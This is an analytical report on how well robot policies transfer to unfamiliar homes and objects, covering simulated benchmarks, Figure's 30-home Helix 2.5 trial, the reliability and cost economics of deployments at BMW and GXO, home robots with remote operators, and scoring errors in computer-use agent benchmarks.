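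For tasks of up to a few minutes, physical control limits robots more than the choice of steps does. On longer chores, keeping track of progress also becomes a serious limit, and better control won't remove it. General-purpose AI models are improving quickly at tasks that depend on reasoning, so the planning part of simulated scores could keep rising quickly. Real robots will benefit fully from better planning only once they can make a delicate movement correctly within a few tries.

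## Unfamiliar homes and objects

A policy's success rate can drop more when it moves to an unfamiliar place than when it moves from a good simulator to a physical robot. For policies trained on real data, simulated scores on short tasks were usually within 14 points of the real ones. When Figure sent humanoids into 30 homes they had never entered, one version of its policy succeeded in 56% of attempts, and a version without pretraining on recordings of people succeeded in 8%. A benchmark that tests policies only in scenes like those they trained in could miss most of that difference, even if its physics were accurate.

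*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues) criticizes LIBERO and similar benchmarks for often using nearly identical environments for training and testing. Homes vary much more. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls coping with new settings and objects the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. It gives the example of a cleaning robot, which finds different objects in different places in every home.

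### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose a robot has learned to fold towels in a laboratory. It can then meet something new in four ways.

- **New objects.** The towel is thicker or larger than any in the training data.
- **New rooms.** The table is lower, the light is dimmer, or a sofa stands where the robot would normally stand.
- **New instructions.** Someone says "get these ready for the cupboard" instead of "fold the towels".
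- **New tasks.** Someone asks the robot to iron a shirt, and its developers never trained it to iron.

So far, "transfer" has meant only handling new objects and new rooms. A robot that transfers perfectly would still need training for each chore, but its maker wouldn't have to send engineers to each house. A robot that could also do new tasks wouldn't need the training or the engineers. Companies often use "generalization" for any of the four, so a forecaster has to check which one a company tested.

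### Changing the scene in simulation

Simulators are good for measuring the effect of novelty because researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Yang, Dagli and colleagues tested five policies on RoboLab's 120 pick-and-place tasks. The policies had learned to control the arm from DROID, a large collection of real recordings, and had not been trained in the simulator. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts.

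π0.5 averages about 80% success on RoboTwin 2.0 after training on demonstrations from the same simulator. Novelty explains only part of the difference from its RoboLab results, because the tasks also differ and RoboLab's images don't quite match real ones.

The wording of instructions alone had a large effect. The team wrote vague, ordinary and specific instructions for the same tasks in the same scenes, and π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3% with the vague ones. General-purpose AI models may largely remove this weakness, since GPT-6 Astra failed only once in Galbot's RoboLab tests.

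The team also varied the lighting, surfaces, object positions and cameras in two easy tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. The table gives success rates for three generations of Physical Intelligence's models, newest first.

| What changed | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Colour of the light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
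| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Table surface | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Object positions, within 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Object positions, within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Position of the external camera | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Position of the wrist camera | 60% | 25% | 10% |

The comparison doesn't include results for the unchanged tasks, so the exact size of each drop is unknown. Yang, Dagli and colleagues put the loss from new backgrounds and tables at under 5%. That is plausible for π0.5 but harder to reconcile with π0-FAST's scores, which were 60% to 70% with new backgrounds and tables and 90% or more under most of the lighting changes.

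The newest model, π0.5, did best in every row, but it started from a higher level and wasn't clearly less sensitive to change. When objects could lie up to 30 centimetres from their usual positions instead of 10, π0.5 lost 34% of its successes, π0-FAST lost 36% and π0 lost 22%. Some of this loss may come from the arm's reach, because the policies did best with objects about half a metre from the robot, which is probably the easiest distance.

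These results matter mainly if simulated robots react to change much as physical ones do, and the evidence suggests that they do. Four of the policies rank in the same order in RoboLab as in RoboArena's physical trials. However, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24, and RoboArena's ratings are not success rates, so they can't confirm that the 28% figure is accurate.

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger check. The researchers ran nearly 800 matched pairs of real and simulated attempts, using three models in a laboratory scene that the models had never seen. They then made changes in both settings, such as moving the camera or the objects. Real and simulated scores were close overall and correlated strongly under each change. The changes affected how the scene looked and how the robot had to move, but none affected only the wording of the instructions.

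The full REALM benchmark varies the test conditions in 15 ways. Some changes affect only the image, such as blur, clutter or a shifted camera. Others affect the instruction, such as referring to an object by its use instead of its name. Others force the robot to move differently because the object is heavier, has a different shape or is in a different place. Sedlacek and colleagues found that the models still had great difficulty with most of these changes.

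Only one of the 15 changes gives the robot an object it has never seen, and the benchmark mostly applies the changes one at a time. A new home changes the light, the background, the furniture height and the objects all at once. In a hypothetical case where each of five changes alone left a policy with 90% of its successes, and the effects multiplied, the policy would keep only 59% (0.9⁵). Real effects could overlap or make each other worse, but a policy that tolerates each change separately can still fail in someone's house.

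### Robots in homes before Figure's trial

Physical Intelligence put robots to work in unfamiliar homes before Figure did. It trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in a variety of real homes, along with data from other robots and captioned images from the web. Robots using π0.5 then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, according to *机器人进家门就能直接干活？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication DeepTech深科技.

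The developers make stronger claims for a successor, π0.7, saying that it follows varied instructions in unfamiliar places, including multi-step tasks with kitchen appliances. They also say it enabled a robot to fold laundry without training on that task, using data from other kinds of robot. If so, the model's training data probably included other robots folding laundry, and the chore was new only to that robot. Reusing data this way would save a company from recording every chore again for each new robot, but it is a smaller step than learning a chore that no robot in the data had done.

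Figure's claims have widened in stages. In its February 2025 announcement, *Helix*, Figure claimed that robots could handle thousands of objects they had not encountered before. In January 2026 its next model, Helix 02, did long chores such as unloading a dishwasher, but only after Figure had collected data in the place where the robot would work. Helix 2.5, announced on 17 September 2026, was meant to remove that requirement.

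### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Figure first trained a network on Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. It then made three policies, one for each chore, by training this network further on examples of that chore recorded elsewhere. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a detailed account from a Korean developer community, describes the rules of the test.

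- **Toys.** The robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with one minute allowed per toy.
- **Towels.** It had to fold four towels and put them in a basket, with three minutes per towel.
- **Bed.** It had to place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. It had one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

An attempt got no credit unless the robot finished the whole chore without a person stepping in for safety. People scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding without following a fixed layout. Figure used one frozen version of each chore's policy in all 30 homes and did not use results from the trial to choose that version.

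To measure how much Index contributed, Figure tested a second set of policies with the same design and chore data but random starting weights. It ran 140 attempts at each chore with each set.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
| All 420 attempts | 35 (8%) | 237 (56%) |

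(Figure's text gives the first total as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.)

If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about 5 points either way (two standard errors). They probably weren't, because an awkward bedroom affects every attempt made in it. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of attempts per home and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same home. With an average of 14 attempts per home and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the margin grows to about 7 points. The effect of Index is far larger than this margin and appeared in all three chores.

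#### What "zero-shot" meant

Figure called the result *zero-shot*, meaning here that the robots had no training examples of the homes or objects. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It set aside the test toys, towels and bedding beforehand, had an AI model check that none of them appeared in the chore data, and had people review the model's findings. The robots used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home.

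The robots had already trained on the three chores. Adcock announced that they worked "without any new training", which is true in that they had no training in the test homes, but could easily mislead someone who had not read the details. 腾讯科技 reports that none of the chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index recordings, but that limit applies to pretraining, and each policy was then trained specifically on its chore. Nobody tested whether a robot could do a fourth chore, or whether one policy could do all three.

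The homes were also unfamiliar in a limited way, because all were rentals in one region. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from 爱范儿, another Chinese technology outlet, notes that rented homes may lack the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet and charging cables in the gaps of a sofa. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) describes the homes in the video as still looking like 30 well-lit showrooms.

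#### How far to trust a company's own test

Figure chose the chores, wrote the rules, ran the trial and published the results, and no outside group has repeated it. The company has a strong interest in the outcome, since investors value it at $39 billion. In the trial's favor, Figure reported 183 failures, fixed the policies in advance and gave no partial credit. 爱范儿 also says the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the people running it did not know which policy they were testing.

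Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it sounds. Figure emphasized that its robots had succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes. With 14 attempts per home and a 56% chance of success on each, that would be almost certain if all the homes were equally hard, so it shows little more than that the robots could do something in every home. Adcock also posted four hours of video, but that is only 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so at normal speed it can show only a small part of the trial.

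### The argument over whether this is generalization

Two roboticists criticized the result soon after Figure published it. One was Tony Zhao, the chief executive of Sunday Robotics, which makes a competing home robot. 极客公园 reports that he defined useful work as generalization plus reliability and pointed out how often Figure's robot failed. Sunday's latest model, ACT-2, folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) in homes outside its training data.

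Figure's 62% for towels and Sunday's 99.1% are not directly comparable. Each Sunday attempt involved one garment, while each Figure attempt involved four towels, all of which had to end up in the basket. If each towel were an independent step, a 62% chance of finishing all four would mean about 89% per towel, so Figure's robot would fail roughly twelve times as often per item as Sunday's. However, Sunday had worked on making one kind of chore reliable, and Figure's humanoid also had to walk and keep its balance.

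Tidying toys had the lowest success rate of the three chores, 40%, but by the same calculation, finishing 14 toys at that rate requires about 94% success per toy. So toys were easier to handle than towels, and tidying them succeeded less often mainly because it had more steps.

Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the robot-control company Synapticon who is now developing humanoid systems, went further than Zhao. He welcomed the publication of real success rates but argued that they are evidence that imitation learning does not generalize. In his view, a system generalizes if it works every time in a new place.

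That definition combines a policy's success rate with how well it transfers, and a forecaster should keep the two apart. A policy that succeeds 56% of the time both where it was trained and in an unfamiliar house transfers perfectly, while one that succeeds 99% of the time in the laboratory and 60% elsewhere transfers badly. To judge how well Figure's policies transfer, we would need to compare the 56% with their success rate in a place where they had trained. Ensslen is right that a robot that fails 44% of the time can't be left to do the chores, but training on recordings of people in other places could hardly have raised success in these homes from 8% to 56% if nothing had transferred.

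Figure partly anticipated the criticism in its announcement. According to 腾讯科技, the company wrote that it had not solved general-purpose humanoids and described the trial as first evidence that whole-body skills can carry over to new places. It expects more data and computing power to raise the score.

Its evidence for that is a scaling curve. Figure trained on four amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly each time the data doubled. Extrapolating from the smaller runs predicted the largest run's error to within 0.54% of the total change. But like Generalist AI's curve, it tracks prediction error, so it can't be used to predict whether eight times as much data would raise the success rate to 65% or 90%.

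### Whether the drop is shrinking

The studies differ in what was new to the policy, so they can't be placed on one trend line.

| Study | New to the policy | Already familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Dagli and colleagues | Simulated scenes, wording, combinations of steps | Picking up and placing |
| Sedlacek and colleagues | Usually one change to the scene, wording or object | Basic skills such as picking and opening |
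| π0.5 in homes | Homes | Kinds of chore |
| π0.7, as claimed | Places, wording, laundry for one robot | Laundry for other robots, probably |
| Helix 2.5 | Homes, furniture, toys, towels, bedding | The three chores |
| ACT-2 | Homes | Folding clothes |

Success in unfamiliar places is clearly rising. On RoboLab's tasks, π0 succeeded in 5.0% of attempts and the newer π0.5 in 28.0%. Both were trained on the same real recordings. It is harder to tell whether the drop in success from familiar to unfamiliar places is shrinking, because few studies test one policy in both.

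The most useful comparison comes from Figure. On a chore that both models did, Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much chore data, even though it was working in the 30 unfamiliar homes and Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where it was tested. So moving to an unfamiliar home now lowers performance by less than one model generation raises it. Helix 2.5 might still do much better in a home it had trained in, and Figure would need to run that test to measure the remaining drop.

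Progress on new tasks is less certain. 极客公园 reports that GPT-6 has raised some roboticists' expectations because it can work out the aim of a task without special training. If such models become fast and precise enough, they may enable robots to do new tasks sooner than more recordings of chores would.

### Whether a simulated benchmark would have predicted the 56%

No simulated benchmark was a sound basis for predicting Figure's result. Before the trial, a forecaster could have chosen about 95% from LIBERO or RoboTwin, 28% from RoboLab, or 12% from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. The 2026 BEHAVIOR winner's 48% was close to Figure's result, but it appeared a month after the trial. The agreement looks like coincidence, because a different policy earned that score on a different robot, doing longer chores that it had trained on.

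RoboLab is the closest comparison, because its policies learned from real data and were tested in scenes they had not been trained in. But its tasks don't involve handling cloth or walking, and Figure's chores depend heavily on both.

Predicting the 56% in simulation would have required running Figure's own policies through whole chores in unfamiliar houses, with bedding and towels that bend realistically. Parts of this exist, such as Kim and colleagues' unseen simulated houses and Yang, Huang and colleagues' simulated cloth, but nobody has yet combined them and checked the result against a trial like Figure's. For now, a company's previous trial in unfamiliar homes predicts its next one better than any simulated score does.

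## From successful trials to regular work in factories and homes

Robots already do paid work in warehouses, laundries and a few car plants, but in most homes they only vacuum floors or mow lawns. Skill explains only part of this difference. A company may profit from a robot with limited skills if it can simplify the job. Even a robot that does well in trials may cost more than the worker it replaces, because the employer also pays for its failures, stoppages and repairs.

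### What 95%, 99% and 99.9% mean over a working day

Suppose a robot handles 1,000 items in a ten-hour shift and a person has to deal with each failure. Dealing with it might take two minutes if the robot drops a box, or ten if it jams the line.

| Success rate | Failures per day | Time between failures | Staff time at 2 minutes each | Staff time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 12 minutes | 1 h 40 min | 8 h 20 min |
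| 99% | 10 | 1 hour | 20 minutes | 1 h 40 min |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10 hours | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the robot succeeds 95% of the time and each failure takes ten minutes to fix, it does ten hours of work but creates more than eight hours of work for people. If each failure took two minutes to fix, the robot would need no more help than one that succeeds 99% of the time and needs ten minutes of help per failure. A success rate therefore can't show whether a robot is good enough for a job unless we also know how long its failures take to fix.

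Rivière and Denain's review for Epoch AI, *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), puts the standard for warehouse picking at over 99% reliability. Roboticists they interviewed put the reliability of working systems above that, possibly at 99.9%. Some jobs tolerate lower reliability. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a tally of contracts and trials, lists sewing robots from Aitu that separate pieces of fabric with 97% success but have an estimated payback time of only 18 months, presumably because a piece that sticks costs little to fix.

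A robot that recovers from its own mistakes needs less help than its success rate suggests. According to Rivière and Denain, a robot run by the startup DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. That means about five bad folds, but nobody had to step in. Working a whole shift without help requires much greater reliability. A robot that needs help with one item in 1,000 would get through 1,000 items alone on slightly more than one day in three. To do so on nine days out of ten, it could need help with only about one item in 10,000.

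Benchmarks rarely include enough attempts to measure reliability at this level. BEHAVIOR's 2026 ranking gave each policy 20 attempts per task, and a policy with a true success rate of 95% would complete all 20 about 36% of the time. A tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 factory tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error. At the same confidence level, that puts its failure rate below about 0.13%, at least in that day's conditions.

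Simulators can easily supply thousands of attempts, but they aren't accurate enough to distinguish between very high success rates. Scores from the best proxy simulations differ from real scores by about 4 percentage points. That error hardly matters when a policy succeeds 60% of the time, but it is nearly as large as the difference between 95% and 99.9%.

### Speed, cost and safety

Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Their argument holds for a robot at 40% of human speed, which does as much in 20 hours as a person does in eight. It is weaker for Figure's humanoid, which sorted parcels at about a quarter of human speed in an hour-long demonstration and at that rate would do five hours' worth of a person's work in 20 hours.

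Speed also affects cost. Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that carries plastic crates called totes. According to Nexithon Technologies, Agility's managers gave investors an illustration in which one robot brings in about $500,000 over five years, or $100,000 a year. The table uses invented hours and speeds to show what a customer would then pay for the amount of work a person does in an hour.

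| Hours worked per year | At full human speed | At 60% of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $17 | $28 |
| 2,000 | $50 | $83 |

A robot that spends most of the year idle or broken can cost several times as much per task as one that runs almost constantly, even if both have the same success rate.

As robots get cheaper, the cost of putting them to work will fall by a smaller percentage. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that Figure has built its 1,000th Figure 03 humanoid, at a cost 90% below the previous model's. The robot itself has historically accounted for well under half the cost of putting it to work. If its share were 40%, a 90% cut would lower the total by 36%.

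Safety measures also add to the cost. Factories fence off many older industrial robots because they are large and move fast. In June 2026, Agility's Jonathan Hurst said that upcoming versions of Digit would be able to work alongside people (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Until those versions arrive, a customer has to pay for space that people can't use while the robot is working.

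### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed how far the best robot of any shape had got on each of 14 tasks, looking at reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or that a person steers, and therefore most industrial robots now at work.

| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied goods; underwater inspection |
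| Pilot | Real use in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the skills work reliably enough to consider real use | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Separate skills work under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
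| Early research | Only fragments of the task work | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three tasks that consist mainly of moving around reached pilots or production, but only one of the 11 that depend on handling objects did. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. They also say navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably than handling skills. Similarly, in the comparisons of simulated and real scores, the simulators did worst on tasks that tolerate little error.

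#### Why robots pick goods but don't cook

Picking an item is a single short task that a robot repeats thousands of times in a place that hardly changes. If the robot can't grip an item, it can leave it for a person without causing other problems. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, appears to work faster than people do. An employee has to bring it to the container, which takes a few minutes, but the robot can then work through the whole container.

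Cooking has many steps, and a robot often can't undo a mistake in one of them. Every kitchen is also different, and the worst failures are dangerous.

Cooking's low grade also reflects a demanding definition of the task. To pass, a robot must prepare the ingredients, make a sandwich, pasta and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Restaurant chefs already use a robot called Zippy to cook meat on a griddle, at about 60% of human speed, after people have peeled and cut the ingredients. If the task had been "cook meat that a chef has prepared", its grade would probably have been much higher. Cooking's place at the earliest stage therefore doesn't rule out restaurants paying for cooking robots soon.

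#### Trials can improve faster than reliability

Robots can quickly go from failing at a task that needs small, precise movements to succeeding some of the time. The designer of the Robot Olympics, a set of household challenges, chose some tasks, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, because he thought they would require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots did them within months using only cameras, he told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). This is evidence against Brooks's view that dexterity needs touch. However, the company's average success rate on the challenges was about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain. At that rate, the station with 1,000 items a day would have about 480 failures daily.

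#### What has changed since February

Laundry and tidying have advanced the most, as Sunday Robotics' and Figure's results in unfamiliar homes show. Those results came from trials, so they strengthen the case for the "validated in the lab" grade but don't show that either company's robot can do the job every day. In factories and warehouses, customers have moved humanoids to harder jobs and planned more sites, but the published numbers are still small.

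### Humanoids at BMW and GXO

Figure's humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. They took parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the deployment lasted 11 months, with more than 90,000 parts loaded and more than 1,250 hours of running time. BMW says the pilot lasted ten months. As of March 2025, just one humanoid was working at the plant, according to a BMW spokesperson quoted in EVXL's *Figure AI’s Humanoid Robots at BMW* (2025).

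The job required the robot to load three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. By these totals, it averaged 72 an hour (90,000 parts in 1,250 hours), or 56% of the required rate. It may have spent some of its running time waiting for the line, so this doesn't prove that it was slow. The 1,250 hours also amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, so the robot was not in daily production for roughly half of the 11 months.

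Figure aimed for correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. It published these targets but not the rates the robot achieved. To meet the 99% target, the robot would have to place each part correctly more than 99% of the time, because 99% accuracy on each part would get all three right in only 97% of cycles. At the required pace, a ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so a robot that just met the 99% target would still make about four mistakes per shift and would have to correct them itself to avoid human interventions.

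The forearm of Figure's robot broke down more often than any other part, because it packed motors, wiring and a circuit board into a small, hot space. Months of daily work exposed this weakness, just as they exposed the loose cable in Agility's robots. For the next model, Figure removed the board and the moving cables.

In June 2026, BMW announced a harder job for the successor, Figure 03. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* explains that the robot takes unsorted parts from large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The parts arrive at different angles and partly cover one another, so the robot can't repeat a fixed movement. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this work a "first demonstration" and gives no success rate or speed. BMW's second humanoid project therefore started again at the trial stage.

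Agility's humanoid robot Digit has worked for longer. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, it lifts totes off small mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. It has moved more than 100,000 totes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Neither company has said how many robot-hours this took, but Agility's investor slides list three robots at GXO, according to Nexithon Technologies.

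The 100,000 totes average about 165 per weekday since the commercial contract began in June 2024, a daily load that a person moving one tote a minute would finish in under three hours. The true total may be well above 100,000, and the robots probably did little in the first months, but the volume is still closer to that of a long trial than that of fully used robots. Agility reports about 98% accuracy while Digit is on task. The company's revenue from all customers was $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

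GXO hasn't yet earned a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years, according to its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher. It is still expanding their use, and EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that Digit will start work in North Carolina and Tennessee. *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* (Brady, 2026) reports that GXO is also running pilots with five humanoid makers and that Kelleher says better hands would be "game-changing".

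This is some evidence against the view that slow-moving organizations set the pace of automation. GXO is signing contracts before the robots pay for themselves, so its small numbers seem to be due more to the robots' abilities and cost than to any reluctance to change. But GXO is only one company, and since it calls itself a "living lab", it may be unusually keen.

Orders and sales are poor evidence that robots are working. Agility's largest order, for 1,000 robots, comes from one customer with ties to the company and depends on the robots meeting agreed milestones. The founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that only a few thousand are working. Nexithon Technologies says customers bought most of the others for entertainment.

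### Arranging the work around the robot

Five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year, according to industry figures in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Most can't adapt to changes. A welding arm is still useful because engineers arrange for every car frame to arrive at the same spot and angle, so the arm only has to repeat one movement. Newer robots that use cameras and neural networks need less of this preparation, but the successful ones still get a lot of it.

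One example is Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows and picks goods in warehouses. The goods sit in mobile shelving units divided into compartments about a foot square. According to Amazon, Vulcan's tool senses how hard it is pressing, so it can push items aside without crushing them. The arm stays in one place, in an area closed to people. When Amazon introduced it in 2025, Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the company's products at close to human speed. Amazon says it also recognized many of the items it couldn't move and signaled for a person to take over. Hogg (2025) reported that Vulcan was working in Spokane, Washington, and being tested in Hamburg, with more sites planned for 2026.

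A robot that can't handle a quarter of the products can still be fit for the job. Suppose, for example, that a warehouse handles 1,000 items a day, of three kinds.

| Kind of item | Items per day | Robot's success rate | Failures if the robot tries them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 99.5% | 3.5 |
| Awkward | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Hard | 100 | 40% | 60 |

If the robot tries every item, it succeeds 91.7% of the time and fails about 84 times a day. If the warehouse sends the awkward and hard items to people, the robot fails three or four times a day and still does 70% of the work, with no change in its skill. This reduction in failures depends on sorting the items correctly beforehand, either by a rule such as weight or by the robot's own estimate of what it can grip.

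The same approach has put robots to work on tasks that are still difficult in general. According to Rivière and Denain, DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed inspection. That is about 2,200 towels a day, of which about 22 failed. Figure's success rate in strangers' homes works out to about 89% per towel. The tests differ in other ways, but DYNA's robots had the advantage of seeing nearly identical towels all day. DYNA hasn't shown that its robots could do a family's mixed laundry commercially.

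The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed, even though the connectors hang on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle. Rivière and Denain put cable work inside a PC case in their second-lowest stage, because no robot had done it in such a cramped space with several kinds of cable. Both judgements can be right, since robots can do one connector task reliably before they are good at connectors in general. A forecaster who waited for that general skill would have been late in predicting CATL's robots, though predicting robot electricians from CATL's success would be far too early.

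Preparing a workplace costs money, so this approach is profitable in only some places. BMW put up safety barriers and partitions and improved its 5G coverage for Figure's robot, as Salvador notes. Suppose preparing a site costs $500,000 and the setup lasts five years, with 300 working days a year. A warehouse that handles 20,000 items a day would pay under 2 cents per item, while one that handles 1,000 would pay 33 cents. Large warehouses and factories will therefore get robots first, and smaller businesses will wait until robots need less preparation. Improvements in transfer matter most for those smaller businesses and for building sites, where the surroundings change too often for preparation to last.

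### Homes and remote operators

Households can't adapt much to a robot. People buy new pans, move the furniture and leave things on the floor, and they wouldn't want a safety fence in the kitchen. Rivière and Denain therefore think that a home robot's range of skills and ability to cope with change matter more than its speed or its success rate on any one chore. They estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market at around $20,000.

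A robot with 90% reliability that did three chores a day would fail about twice a week. At the 56% success rate in Figure's home trials, it would fail about nine times. Many people would put up with two badly folded loads of washing a week, but not with two broken glasses or a pan left on a hot stove. The 90% threshold seems reasonable for laundry and tidying but much too low for cooking or caring for a frail person. Rivière and Denain also calculate that the robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit. That assumes the robot needs no repairs and can do everything the cleaner does.

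NEO, a humanoid from 1X that costs $20,000 or $499 a month, is the clearest test of this market. 1X has started production at a factory in Hayward, California, and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The robot is supposed to open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself from the first day. If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, as The Robot Report describes. When 1X began taking orders, a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO saw it do nothing autonomously, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. 1X has since given NEO hands that sense touch and control their grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, noted in July that it still needed reliable autonomy for everyday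 chores.

Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, had shown less by February 2026. It picked up a trash bag, opened an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in, but it did this in a training warehouse and didn't have to take the bag out of an indoor bin, tie it or carry it outside.

Companies can use remote operators to sell home robots that can't yet do the chores on their own, so the number of robots in homes is a misleading measure of progress. When one operator steers one robot, the household is in effect hiring a cleaner who works through a machine, probably more slowly than in person. If an operator costs $25 an hour, NEO's entire monthly fee would pay for 20 hours of operator time, or about 40 minutes a day, with nothing left to cover the robot itself.

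The savings begin when one person can look after many robots. If each robot needs help for 5% of its working time, an operator can serve at most 20, and fewer in practice because some requests will overlap. Loki Robotics has run its cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and says many unusual situations still required an operator. Its customers are organizations with long corridors and regular routines, which makes its job easier than 1X's.

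1X expects the remote sessions to teach NEO the chores it can't yet do. If that works, the minutes of human help per hour of chores should fall from month to month in the same homes. A forecaster would learn much more about household automation from that number than from 1X's delivery figures.

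## What computer-use benchmarks show where physics plays no part

A *computer-use agent* is an AI model that operates a computer by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. Researchers test these agents in a sandbox, as they do most robots. But an agent's sandbox is usually a *virtual machine*, a complete computer running inside another one, with the same kinds of spreadsheet program and web browser that office workers use. When the agent clicks a button, the program responds as it would on an ordinary computer.

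If an agent does well on a computer-use benchmark but badly at real work, then the work must be longer, less familiar or less tidy than the test, the agent must be unreliable in a way the score doesn't reflect, or the scoring must be faulty. Robot benchmarks can have all these problems too, so computer-use agents give a rough idea of how much robots' scores would still mislead forecasters if simulators had perfect physics.

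Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, completed 83.5% of the tasks in the standard desktop benchmark, but only 20.6% of those in its longer successor and 8.3% of a set of real freelance projects.

### Short tasks on desktops and websites

The standard desktop benchmark, OSWorld (2024), has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as the LibreOffice office suite and the Thunderbird email program. When the agent stops, a checking program inspects the files and settings on the virtual machine. People solve about 72% of the tasks. WebArena (2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and people solve about 78% of them.

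Early agents solved about 12% of OSWorld tasks and 15% of WebArena tasks. By early 2026 the best scores were 66.3% and 74.3%. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, according to Towards AI's *TAI #209*. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the same version. People scored 72% on the original OSWorld, so the comparison isn't exact, but the best agents are no longer clearly worse than people at tasks this short.

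### Errors in the checking programs

Checking programs sometimes reject correct work. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and two groups of people independently judged 104 runs, including all those the models disagreed on. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 23 runs (15.3%). In 16 of these the agent had done the task acceptably, and in the other seven the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, depended on the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

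The share of wrong verdicts was 17.5% for OSWorld (57 runs) and 21.7% for WebArena (23 runs). These errors lower scores slightly. Opus 4.8 failed 16.5% of OSWorld-Verified, and if 17.5% of those failures were wrongly marked, its true success rate would be about 86%.

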